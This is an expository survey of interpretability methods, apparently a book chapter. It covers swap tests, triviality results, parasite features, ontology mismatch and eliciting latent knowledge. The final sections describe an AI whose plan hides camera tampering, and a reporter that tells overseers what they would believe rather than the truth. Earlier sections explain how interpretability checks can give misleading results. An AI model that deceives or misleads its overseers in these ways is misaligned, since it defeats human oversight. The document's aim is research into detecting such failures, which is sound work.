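Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to compute (o1 and o2) or o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are each a simple comparison of two symbols. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a location for the final answer with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was true. In the group where it was false, the final answer was just o3, which suggests that the location held only o3.

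A rough calculation supports this. If the location holds only o3, the swap always gives the right answer when the source's o3 is true. When the source's o3 is false, the answer depends on the value of "o1 and o2" in the base, but it should depend on the value in the source. Each of o1, o2 and o3 is true half the time, so "o1 and o2" is true a quarter of the time and has the same value in both inputs with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

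Li and colleagues recovered the whole formula by adding "o1 and o2" as a variable and repeating the procedure. This also ruled out (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), a formula that always gives the same answers but computes them in different steps.

The second test used a prompt with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, finds the answer by storing the position of the right statement. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, and these pairs mostly involved questions about the first three statements and the last. On new inputs, IIA was 90% among those selected by a rule that kept only questions about these four positions, and 98% among those selected by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder. The map is therefore accurate for the ends of the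 list but not for the middle. Such scores should be reported with the share of inputs selected, since a strict enough rule could raise IIA by excluding almost all of them.

The third test shows that a high score within a group can be misleading. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's states that stored the language spoken in a city separately from other facts, such as its country. On held-out swaps, IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting then produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The same problem affects the logic-task inputs where "o1 and o2" is true, because the final answer is then always "true". A group's score is informative only if swaps within the group should often change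 the answer. This holds for the positions in the list, since swapping two different positions should produce a different name.

### Checking every step

IIA compares final outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the steps in between match. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require agreement at every step. They divide the network into a sequence of components and match each one with a step of a symbolic program. An *abstraction* function turns the state after each component into symbols, much as a probe does. A *concretization* function does the reverse, turning symbols into a complete network state. The description must then satisfy four axioms, each with an error rate of at most ε:

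| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The symbols read from the network after step i, and those the program has computed from the input by then |
| Component equivalence | The symbols read after step i, and the result of applying the program's step i to the symbols read before it |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program replaces all of the first i steps |
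| Component replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program replaces step i alone |

Component equivalence is the commuting square condition with a small share of exceptions allowed. Prefix equivalence is a separate requirement because small errors at each step can add up, as they do over long runs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier analysis of a modular addition network tested individual components but not prefixes.

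The running network satisfies all four axioms without error. Suppose the concretization function turns B1 = false into H1 = 1 and H2 = 0. This is the wrong state for an input that begins 0, 1, but the answer stays the same because the rest of the network uses only the sum of H1 and H2, which depends only on whether the values in pair 1-2 match.

The axioms don't show which units carry that information. An abstraction function could read B1 from K5, a unit that has no effect on the output, while the concretization function fills in all the K units correctly, and every axiom would still hold. A swap test on K5 gives 50%, which exposes the mistake. The two approaches therefore work best together, and Palumbo and colleagues also regard theirs as complementary to causal abstraction.

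The main case study is a small network built like a language model and trained on *2-SAT*. Each problem lists ten conditions on up to five variables, such as "x0 or x1" and "x1 or not x2", and the network must determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. The network trained on 60% of two million problems, half of them solvable, and reached 99.76% accuracy on the rest.

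Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network first groups the symbols into conditions and then checks the 32 possible ways to assign true or false to five variables. They inferred the first step from which symbols the network combines. For the second, they trained decision trees (nested yes-or-no questions) to imitate the network. Because this part of the description is fitted to examples, like a DAS rotation, it needs the same kind of held-out test. They used a separate set of 200,000 problems for the analysis, again divided into training and test parts.

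They report that the description satisfies the axioms, as does the earlier description of the modular-addition network. Any description satisfies them if ε is large enough, so the error rate for each axiom matters more than whether the description passes. The description also applies only to problems of this size. A problem with 30 variables has over a billion possible assignments, and a network that solved such problems would almost certainly need a different method.

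## Why a high score can show nothing

Researchers usually find a map that passes a swap test by searching for one, and a wide enough search can find such a map for almost any network and almost any symbolic model of its task.

### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone could swap the states of a trained network. Geiger and colleagues credit the best-known arguments to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), and mention an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. Suppose a computation alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we map its first and third states to A and its second and fourth to B, the rock has carried out four steps of the computation. We can do the same for any sequence of states, so if every mapping is allowed, the rock carries out every computation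 of this kind. Philosophers call these *triviality arguments* because they make it trivially true that a system performs a computation.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that pairing states is not enough. The computation's state usually has several components, and each needs its own part of the physical system. The causal links between the physical parts must also match the links between the components, including in situations that never occurred. The rock fails because we made the pairing after the fact, and we can't use it to predict what the rock would have done if one component had been different.

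Swap tests seem to meet Chalmers's requirements, because each symbolic variable gets its own coordinates and each swap tests what happens when one variable changes and the others don't. But these tests still don't rule out trivial maps if the researcher can also choose the coordinates freely.

### A circuit that passes after recoding

The second circuit for the running example shows how a high score can be uninformative. Its variable D1 represents whether pair 1-2 is "same" but is unused, and its variable D2 computes the answer directly from the inputs.

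Geiger and colleagues point out that a reversible recoding turns this circuit into the first one. Let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be true when D1 and D2 agree. To go back, let D2 be true when B1 and B2 agree. Here is the earlier swap of B1, with 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source:

| Run | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | true | false | no |
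| Source | false | false | false | true | no |
| Base with the source's B1 | false | true | false | false | yes |

The first circuit also predicts "yes". All 256 swaps pass, because the recoding computes whether B1 and B2 agree and writes the result into D2. The second circuit never compares the two pairs' results in a separate step, so the comparison that the test seems to detect happens inside the map.

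### A theorem about almost every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that recodings like this exist very widely. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. Under five assumptions, some invertible change of coordinates in each layer makes the algorithm pass every swap test on the network:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images do.
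2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. It fails for the 13-variable network, whose first hidden layer produces the same values for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). No map of that layer can recover X1, so an algorithm that needs X1 itself at that point would fail there. The third assumption can fail when a model has very many possible outputs, but a study they cite found this to be rare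 in practice.

The proof works because a single real number can identify an entire input. We change the coordinates so that each new one identifies the input on its own. To read a symbolic variable from its coordinate, we look up the input and calculate the value the variable should have.

Suppose there are 16 inputs, and a layer has one coordinate for B1 and one left over. A normal run on input 7 gives the pair (7, 7). If we copy the first coordinate from input 3, we get (3, 7), which no normal run produces. Of the 256 possible pairs, only 16 occur in normal runs. We can choose which network state each of the other 240 pairs stands for, so we pick one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them for each pair to have its own, which keeps the map invertible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

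Such a map is a lookup table of correct answers. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network and every input, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from examples, or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Their experiments show that training can find maps that are nearly as empty. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a *RevNet*, a network designed to be invertible. Its size controls how complicated the map can be.

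The first experiments used the equality task on random vectors and networks with three layers of 16 units. When the map was a rotation, the score for the two "same" relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, the score was almost perfect in every layer on swaps not used in training. The earlier conclusion that the relations are no longer separate by the third layer therefore depends on assuming that a rotation would find them. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% in the best of five attempts.

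The RevNet failed on one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the RevNet was too small. When trained on 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on the training data. A low score can therefore reflect the limits of the map rather than the absence of the algorithm.

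The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben gave the apple to", where the answer is "Anna". The symbolic model's one variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. After training, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million could not. Yet the RevNet gave perfect scores on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the symbolic model with the two trained models that could not do the task, although their scores were lower.

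The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect scores at every stage of training. Scores from a rotation followed the model's progress much more closely. They were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, though, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

On the smallest untrained model, the RevNet's training error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so stopping the search early could have led to the opposite conclusion.

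The theorem needs its fifth assumption because a network that can't do the task cannot pass every swap. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual wrong answer. Random pairs seldom include this case, so anyone who reports IIA should also report the network's ordinary accuracy.

Checking accuracy doesn't help when the network solves the task. Let P, Q and R each be a comparison of two objects. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one network to store the steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. From that layer on, linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for the formula each network had learned. For the other formula, they gave about 75% on the first network and 65%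 on the second. The RevNet gave almost perfect scores for both formulas on both networks, so its scores couldn't show which formula the researchers had trained each network to use.

Swap tests therefore face a problem close to the one D'Avila Garcez and Odense warned about for logical rules, that an arbitrary encoding could make any network satisfy any of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that the network stores in other ways, while those who allow any map will find whatever they look for. Nobody has a principled rule for setting a limit between the two. The dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which led to control tasks, was about the same trade-off and was never settled.

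### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out the lookup table in the proof, but linear maps can fail in another way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's state. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the state along the other changes the output. A *parasite feature* uses differences along the first direction to move the state along the second, which makes it look as though the network connects them.

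Suppose a language model's state contains two numbers. The first, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second, *n*, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" if *n* is above zero and "is" otherwise, and never uses *g* to choose the verb. Now take the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects need plural verbs. We define new coordinates u = g and v = n − g, so that n = u + v, and swap u:

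| Run | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Base with the source's u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

The verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts. In the other direction, copying u from "the man" into "the woman" makes n equal to −3, and the verb is "is", again as predicted. The map is linear and invertible, and a researcher who saw only these swaps would conclude that gender controls the verb.

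In general, swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the base state to

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

where the map reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. In the example r is (1, 0), which reads only gender, and w is (1, 1), which changes gender and number together.

*Parasite Features* proves when this works for every pair of inputs. Along the separating direction, let the two groups lie beyond +d and −d, with positions inside each group differing by at most s. Along the steering direction, let positions beyond +t give one output and positions beyond −t the other. Normal states lie at most m from zero in that direction and at least c from either boundary. If the map multiplies differences by k as it carries them from one direction to the other, a swap between groups moves the state by more than 2dk. To be sure of crossing to the other output,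 it needs to move by at least m + t. A swap within a group moves the state by at most sk, which has to stay below c. A suitable k therefore exists whenever

(m + t)/(2d) < c/s.

With d = 1, s = 0.2, t = 0.5, m = 1 and c = 0.5, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 satisfies the condition. The condition does not test whether the network itself ever connects the two directions. Networks tend to group inputs by their properties, so *Parasite Features* predicts that many pairs of directions will qualify.

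Rotations are safer because they read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference. They can still produce a parasite if the groups are far enough apart. The proof for rotations requires d > m + t and a limit on the spread within each group.

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the state, applies an adjustable linear change to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out sentences. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, so ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation,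 was misleading there too. *Parasite Features* leaves open whether that rotation had found a parasite, but English has no rule that makes verb number depend on the subject's gender, and a large effect can't be evidence that the model follows one.

### The carried one

Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, and the model's ordinary output refutes it by having "is" after "the woman". A hypothesis about addition is harder to dismiss. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that language models might use a variable for this carry. If they do, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

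Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers using rotations had not found the variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used slightly more flexible maps, which passed the swap tests and did best in layer 20. One could easily have concluded that the variable had been there all along and that finding it only took a better map.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a wrong amount, from 1 to 9 instead of 10. For each of these amounts, they found a map that worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. A swap could turn 91 into 88 about as reliably as into 81. Since no sensible account of addition has a carry worth 3, the map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this pathway to carry.

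They also removed the two-dimensional subspace the original map had found, by setting the state's component in it to zero. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points, over ten trials, so the original subspace may matter slightly more than a random one. By contrast, the same model failed on most ordinary sums when Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 units they had linked to addition. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small loss doesn't prove that they never used it.

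A third check is to map the two-dimensional subspace. The researchers move a randomly chosen prompt's state to each point and record how the output changes. They then mark where the prompts' unaltered states lie. If the network uses the feature, each group of prompts should already lie in the region that produces its output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern when, as a comparison, they mapped real subject-verb agreement, where singular subjects take "is" and plural ones "are".

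The landscapes for gender and for the carry looked different. All the prompts lay in a central area where the output didn't change. The two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, and the regions that changed the output lay at the two ends of the other diagonal, so moving from one group to the other in the normal way would not have reached either region.

This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but the paper gives only one landscape for a feature it classifies as faithful. Its definition of a parasite also doesn't require the two directions to be perpendicular, and a parasite whose directions overlap could produce a less revealing landscape. These results also don't show that Llama has no variable for the carry, because the model may store one in a form that linear maps can't find.

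### Illusions, unusual states and rival explanations

Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose unit q separates the inputs but has no effect on anything later. Unit z is zero on every input, but would change the output if it became active. If two inputs differ by 1 in q, swapping their values along the direction halfway between q and z changes each unit by 0.5. This activates z and changes the output, although neither unit affects the output in normal runs.

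Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they depend on a part of the state that the network does not use. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful feature can also extend into an unused part. Suppose a network stores a fact in two units, both 1 when the fact is true and 0 when it is false, but later layers use only the first. The natural direction for the fact runs through both units. A swap along that direction changes the second unit, which has no effect on later layers, but it also copies the fact into the first unit, which they do use.

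According to *Parasite Features*, a result is unfaithful when the two directions are causally unrelated. This covers Makelov's illusions as a special case, and it avoids Wu's objection because the separating direction may be useful elsewhere in the network. But "causally unrelated" has no formal definition. The paper offers two conditions, either of which should normally be enough: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or the two directions don't interact in the network's computation. Gender and verb number meet the first condition in English. Carrying a one and adding ten are obviously related, so the verdict on the carry depends on the measurements, which are strong but not conclusive.

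Grant and colleagues (2025) approached the problem through *divergent states*, which an intervention produces but normal runs don't. Some are harmless because the unusual part has no effect. Others activate hidden pathways, as when unit z becomes active. Rejecting every swap that puts the network in an unusual state won't catch every parasite. In the gender example, the first swap gives g = 1 and n = 1. This state is normal because "the women" produces it, even though "the man" and "the woman" don't. Only the reverse swap, with n = −3, would look suspicious.

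*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, is about whether a network's explanation is unique. Several algorithms can fit one network, and one algorithm can fit several places in it, so passing a test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. Parasites add to the explanations that pass, and even if only one map passed, it might be a parasite.

### How far the replies go

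One reply, which Geiger and colleagues discuss using the recoded circuit, is that even a contrived map gives real control. Setting B1 to false in that circuit means holding D1 at false and rewiring D2 to indicate whether pair 3-4 is "different". This is awkward, but it changes the answer exactly as setting B1 to false does in the simple circuit. They think the recoded circuit even meets the three conditions for representing sameness, since it carries the information, uses it and can get it wrong. They also compare the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues to results in which successful behaviour guarantees that some matching structure exists inside the system. On this reading, the proof shows how to manipulate a network as if it ran a given algorithm.

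That is enough for someone who only wants to steer the output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network does without intervention. A reviewer checking that gender never influences a decision would get a false alarm from the parasite in the example, even though the parasite does control the verb. And if the same guarantee holds for every algorithm that solves the task, it gives no reason to prefer one of them as an explanation.

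Geiger and colleagues argue that these questions are best pursued together with generalization and prediction. A result from Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports them, because testing on new names distinguished an empty map from a plausible one. In their main test on Pythia, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When they used separate sets of names, the RevNet found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model its score was still perfect, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

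New inputs don't expose every false map, though. The RevNet's scores for the wrong logical formula came from newly drawn random inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also built a false map that still worked when the vocabulary changed. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether short reviews of meals or shows were positive or negative. The map made the topic control the answer, with shows positive and meals negative. When they copied the topic from praise of a breakfast into praise of a concert, "negative" became more likely. On held-out reviews, in which every noun and adjective was new, swaps between topics made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

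A lookup table fails on new names because it has no entries for them, whereas a parasite still works on new meals and shows because it uses a direction that does separate the two. To catch a parasite, a researcher needs a test other than more swaps of the same kind, such as checking whether the supposed mechanism predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs without intervention.

Another reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. They say their results on Pythia incline them towards linear maps, but admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown a causal variable to be stored nonlinearly, so the restriction is a reasonable starting point. But it doesn't solve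 the problem of parasites, and if a linear search fails, as rotations did for the carry, the researcher still can't tell whether the variable is missing or stored in another form.

Philosophers have proposed other restrictions, such as limiting which parts of a system can carry meaning, or requiring that meaning involve more than causal role. Each would need its own justification, because researchers who adopt a restriction only to exclude maps they dislike are fitting the test to the result they want.

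A proof could show how much the maps that pass the tests can differ under a given restriction. A block of coordinates is *identifiable* if all the maps that pass find the same block, up to a reversible recoding inside it. For linear maps, swap tests of whole blocks can't establish more than this, because rotating or stretching the coordinates within a block, while leaving the others alone, doesn't change the result of swapping the entire block. An identifiable block therefore has a meaning as a whole, though its separate coordinates may not.

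The gender example shows what such a proof has to assume. Suppose we are looking for the true rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, but all the feminine subjects in our tests are plural and all the masculine ones are singular. A block that reads g then passes as well as one that reads n. If gender and number vary independently, the block has to read mainly n, but it can still write to g, because changing g doesn't affect the verb. Ruling out both possibilities requires inputs that vary the concepts separately and a state in which every direction affects some output that the tests measure. Large networks contain many directions that a given task never uses, so the second requirement will often not be met.

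## When the network's concepts do not fit the ontology

A map can only return concepts from its list, but the network learned without that list. The network's distinctions may be finer or coarser than the ontology's, or about something else. Improving the map won't help in these cases, because the problem is the list of concepts.

### Four kinds of misfit

| Misfit | How it shows in the data | What to do |
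|---|---|---|
| One symbol, several network concepts | Each feature is right when active but finds only some of the symbol's examples; together they find nearly all | Map all the features to the symbol, or split the symbol if changing each feature has a different effect |
| Several symbols, one network concept | Probes confuse the symbols, and swapping one for the other doesn't change the output when it should | Merge the symbols into a broader one |
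| A symbol with no counterpart | Probes trained on labels do no better than their controls at any layer | Leave the symbol unmapped and report the gap |
| A network concept with no symbol | A feature affects the output, but no combination of symbols predicts when it is active | Leave those states unmapped, or add a symbol |

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found examples of most of these in ESM-2, a small language model trained on protein sequences. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its layers and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists label parts of proteins.

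One feature marks two positions in every tyrosine recombinase region (tyrosine recombinases are a type of enzyme). Every position it marks is inside such a region, but the regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so it covers only 1.1% of them. Simon and Zou therefore count a region as found if the feature marks any part of it, which raises the feature's F1 score from about 0.02 to 1. That is reasonable for checking whether a protein contains such a region, but it hides the mismatch between the feature and the concept, which matters to anyone who needs to know where the region begins and ends.

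Splits like this may come from the SAE rather than the network. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with none for punctuation in general, and notes that larger SAEs split concepts more. Zhang and colleagues define a split as a set of narrow features that together cover a broad one and barely overlap. But features can meet that definition even if the network uses them all in the same way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore calls for a causal test of whether the narrow features have distinct roles.

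A symbol can also be too narrow for the feature it is matched to. Three features matched one family of barrel-shaped proteins, but only one, with an F1 score of 0.998, was specific to that family. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to other barrels, so a broader symbol would describe them better.

In any one layer, features matched at most 143 of the 433 concepts. The network's own units matched at most 15, so someone who checked only the units would have concluded that at least 418 concepts were missing. It is reasonable to suspect that a concept has no counterpart in the network only if labelled probes also fail to find it.

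Simon and Zou matched fewer than 20% of the network's features to Swiss-Prot concepts. One unlabelled group responded to glycosyltransferases, a known type of enzyme, so a missing label doesn't imply that biologists lack the concept. A feature also may not reflect anything the network learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still matched single amino acids, which are the network's inputs.

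### Revising the list

Merging symbols makes a test easier. If three symbols are equally common, always answering with the same one is right a third of the time. If two of them are merged, always answering with the merged symbol is right two-thirds of the time. A revised ontology therefore needs a new baseline. It also needs new test data, because the old results prompted the revision.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect a missing concept. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But going underground shortens both distances, because they are measured along the smaller sphere at that depth, and the traveller has no concept of depth to explain this.

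The method compares the directions of two known concepts with the direction of an SAE feature. The three are "frustrated" if the sign of the similarity between the known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their similarities to the feature. Here the two distances are negatively related to each other and to depth, so the three are frustrated. In 50 simulations, frustration was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005), but only when the similarity measure gave more weight to directions that affected the task. With ordinary similarities, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

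Frustration doesn't prove that a concept is missing, though. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are negatively related in every pair, which is a natural arrangement for mutually exclusive concepts such as cat, dog and bird. A feature for "bird" would frustrate "cat" and "dog" even if the ontology already contained all three. The measure is best used to suggest possible missing concepts, which then need their own tests.

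New concepts also need names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words rather than using the nearest existing ones. In 2017 researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that the unit's concept probably differs from the human one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests checking whether a person has learned such a concept by having them predict it on new examples.

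### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a test of this kind with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters:

1. Take positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
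2. Compare the line of play AlphaZero chooses with lines it rejects. Find a direction v, using as few units as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's states along the chosen and rejected lines.
3. Keep only concepts that can be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom finds the right moves. Train it on positions that illustrate the concept and test it on others.
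4. Keep only concepts whose direction is easier to rebuild from the network's states on AlphaZero's games than from its states on human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. In one late layer, AlphaZero's states spanned 8,269 dimensions on positions from its own games and 7,857 on the same number of positions from human games, which suggests that its games contain something extra. The raw positions spanned nearly equal numbers of dimensions (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games).

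Four grandmasters then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

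Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. This is encouraging, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated solutions. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero had such a control, and training on random positions helped that version much less. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle, and on one concept a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a puzzle afterwards.

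The fourth step also can't show that people lack a concept, because it tests only whether the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Many of the ideas had familiar parts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, as human players do, but it did so to prepare an unusual queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. If so, an ontology could contain every component concept but lack the rules for when each one is relevant.

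Researchers disagree about whether such gaps will shrink. Wentworth and Lorell point out that networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that different networks tend to learn similar ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen as machines surpass them.

### What the network knows and what a person would believe

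In chess, a strong program can check the answer, but the problem is harder when the network has information that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake one. To predict that video, the network must represent the tampering somewhere in its state.

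Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", a map from the network's states to answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" A *direct translator* reports what the network's state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person who watched the video would believe. Suppose the state contains three numbers: d is 1 if the diamond is there, c is 1 if the camera shows it, and s is 1 if the video contains a visible sign of tampering. The direct translator reads d, and the human simulator computes c − s:

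| Case | d | c | s | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Open theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Clumsy tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Undetectable tampering | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | **yes** |

People can label only the first three cases correctly, and the two maps agree on those cases, so holding some of them out for a test won't distinguish the maps. If people mislabel some cases in a predictable way, the human simulator fits the labels better than the other map does.

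*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the feedback is always correct in training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't show that this will happen, and it doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems by examining their internal states. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so a mismatch between ontologies adds to the difficulty.

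*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for linear translations from a model's features to a person's. The cases people understand remove the ambiguity if they are varied enough. In the vault, however, they can't be varied enough. People understand a case when their verdict is right, so d = c − s in every case they understand. All of these cases therefore lie in one plane, and undetectable tampering lies outside it. The same problem arises whenever a person's verdict is a linear function of the network's features.

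Setting d to 0 while leaving c and s alone could distinguish the two maps, because it changes only the direct translator's answer. But someone would first have to find d in the network, which is what the map was needed for.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complex or slow reporters, which might favour the direct translator. The translator seems simpler than a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But if the network is large and its concepts are far from human ones, translating them could be more complex than imitating a person. Penalising slow reporters fails for similar reasons unless the training questions are hard enough, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of questions exists.

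The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that give different answers when the video is the same but the world is different. A human simulator can't do this, but a reporter that followed the simulator except when some irrelevant hidden fact was true could, so this sensitivity alone isn't enough.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that concepts called natural latents are translatable, but this offers limited help here, because either of two observations alone must be enough to determine such a concept. A bicycle's colour roughly qualifies, since any small patch of its frame shows it. The diamond's presence would qualify if each of two independent sensors always revealed it, but tampering can stop the sensors from showing whether the diamond is there.

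### Three diagrams for translating between ontologies

In *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, Jenner asks whether a commuting square could single out the direct translator. Let w be the state of the world and T its next step. The network describes the world as a(w) and predicts its next description with a rule n. People describe the world as h(w), based on what they observe, and predict their next description with a rule p. The problem is to choose the translation τ from the network's descriptions to people's.

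The simplest condition is τ(a(w)) = h(w), which requires the translation of the network's description to match the one people would have reached themselves. A τ that meets this condition is the human simulator, which repeats people's mistakes and omits anything they would have missed.

A proposal by Scott Viteri leaves out the world and compares only the two models:

τ(n(x)) = p(τ(x)).

Translating the network's prediction must give the same result as translating its current state and letting people predict from there. But a translation can meet this condition by describing an imaginary world that is easy to predict. For example, if people expect a diamond in a quiet vault to stay there, translating every state as "quiet vault with a diamond" meets the condition perfectly.

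*Imitative generalisation* brings the world back by choosing a translation that helps people predict what they will later observe. One way to write this is

p(τ(a(w))) ≈ h(T(w)).

The imaginary quiet vault now fails as soon as people see an open theft. Undetectable tampering is still a problem, because "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone and the camera is faked" both predict a video of a diamond. The true description has an advantage only if the difference eventually becomes visible, for example when a fake screen in front of the camera tears.

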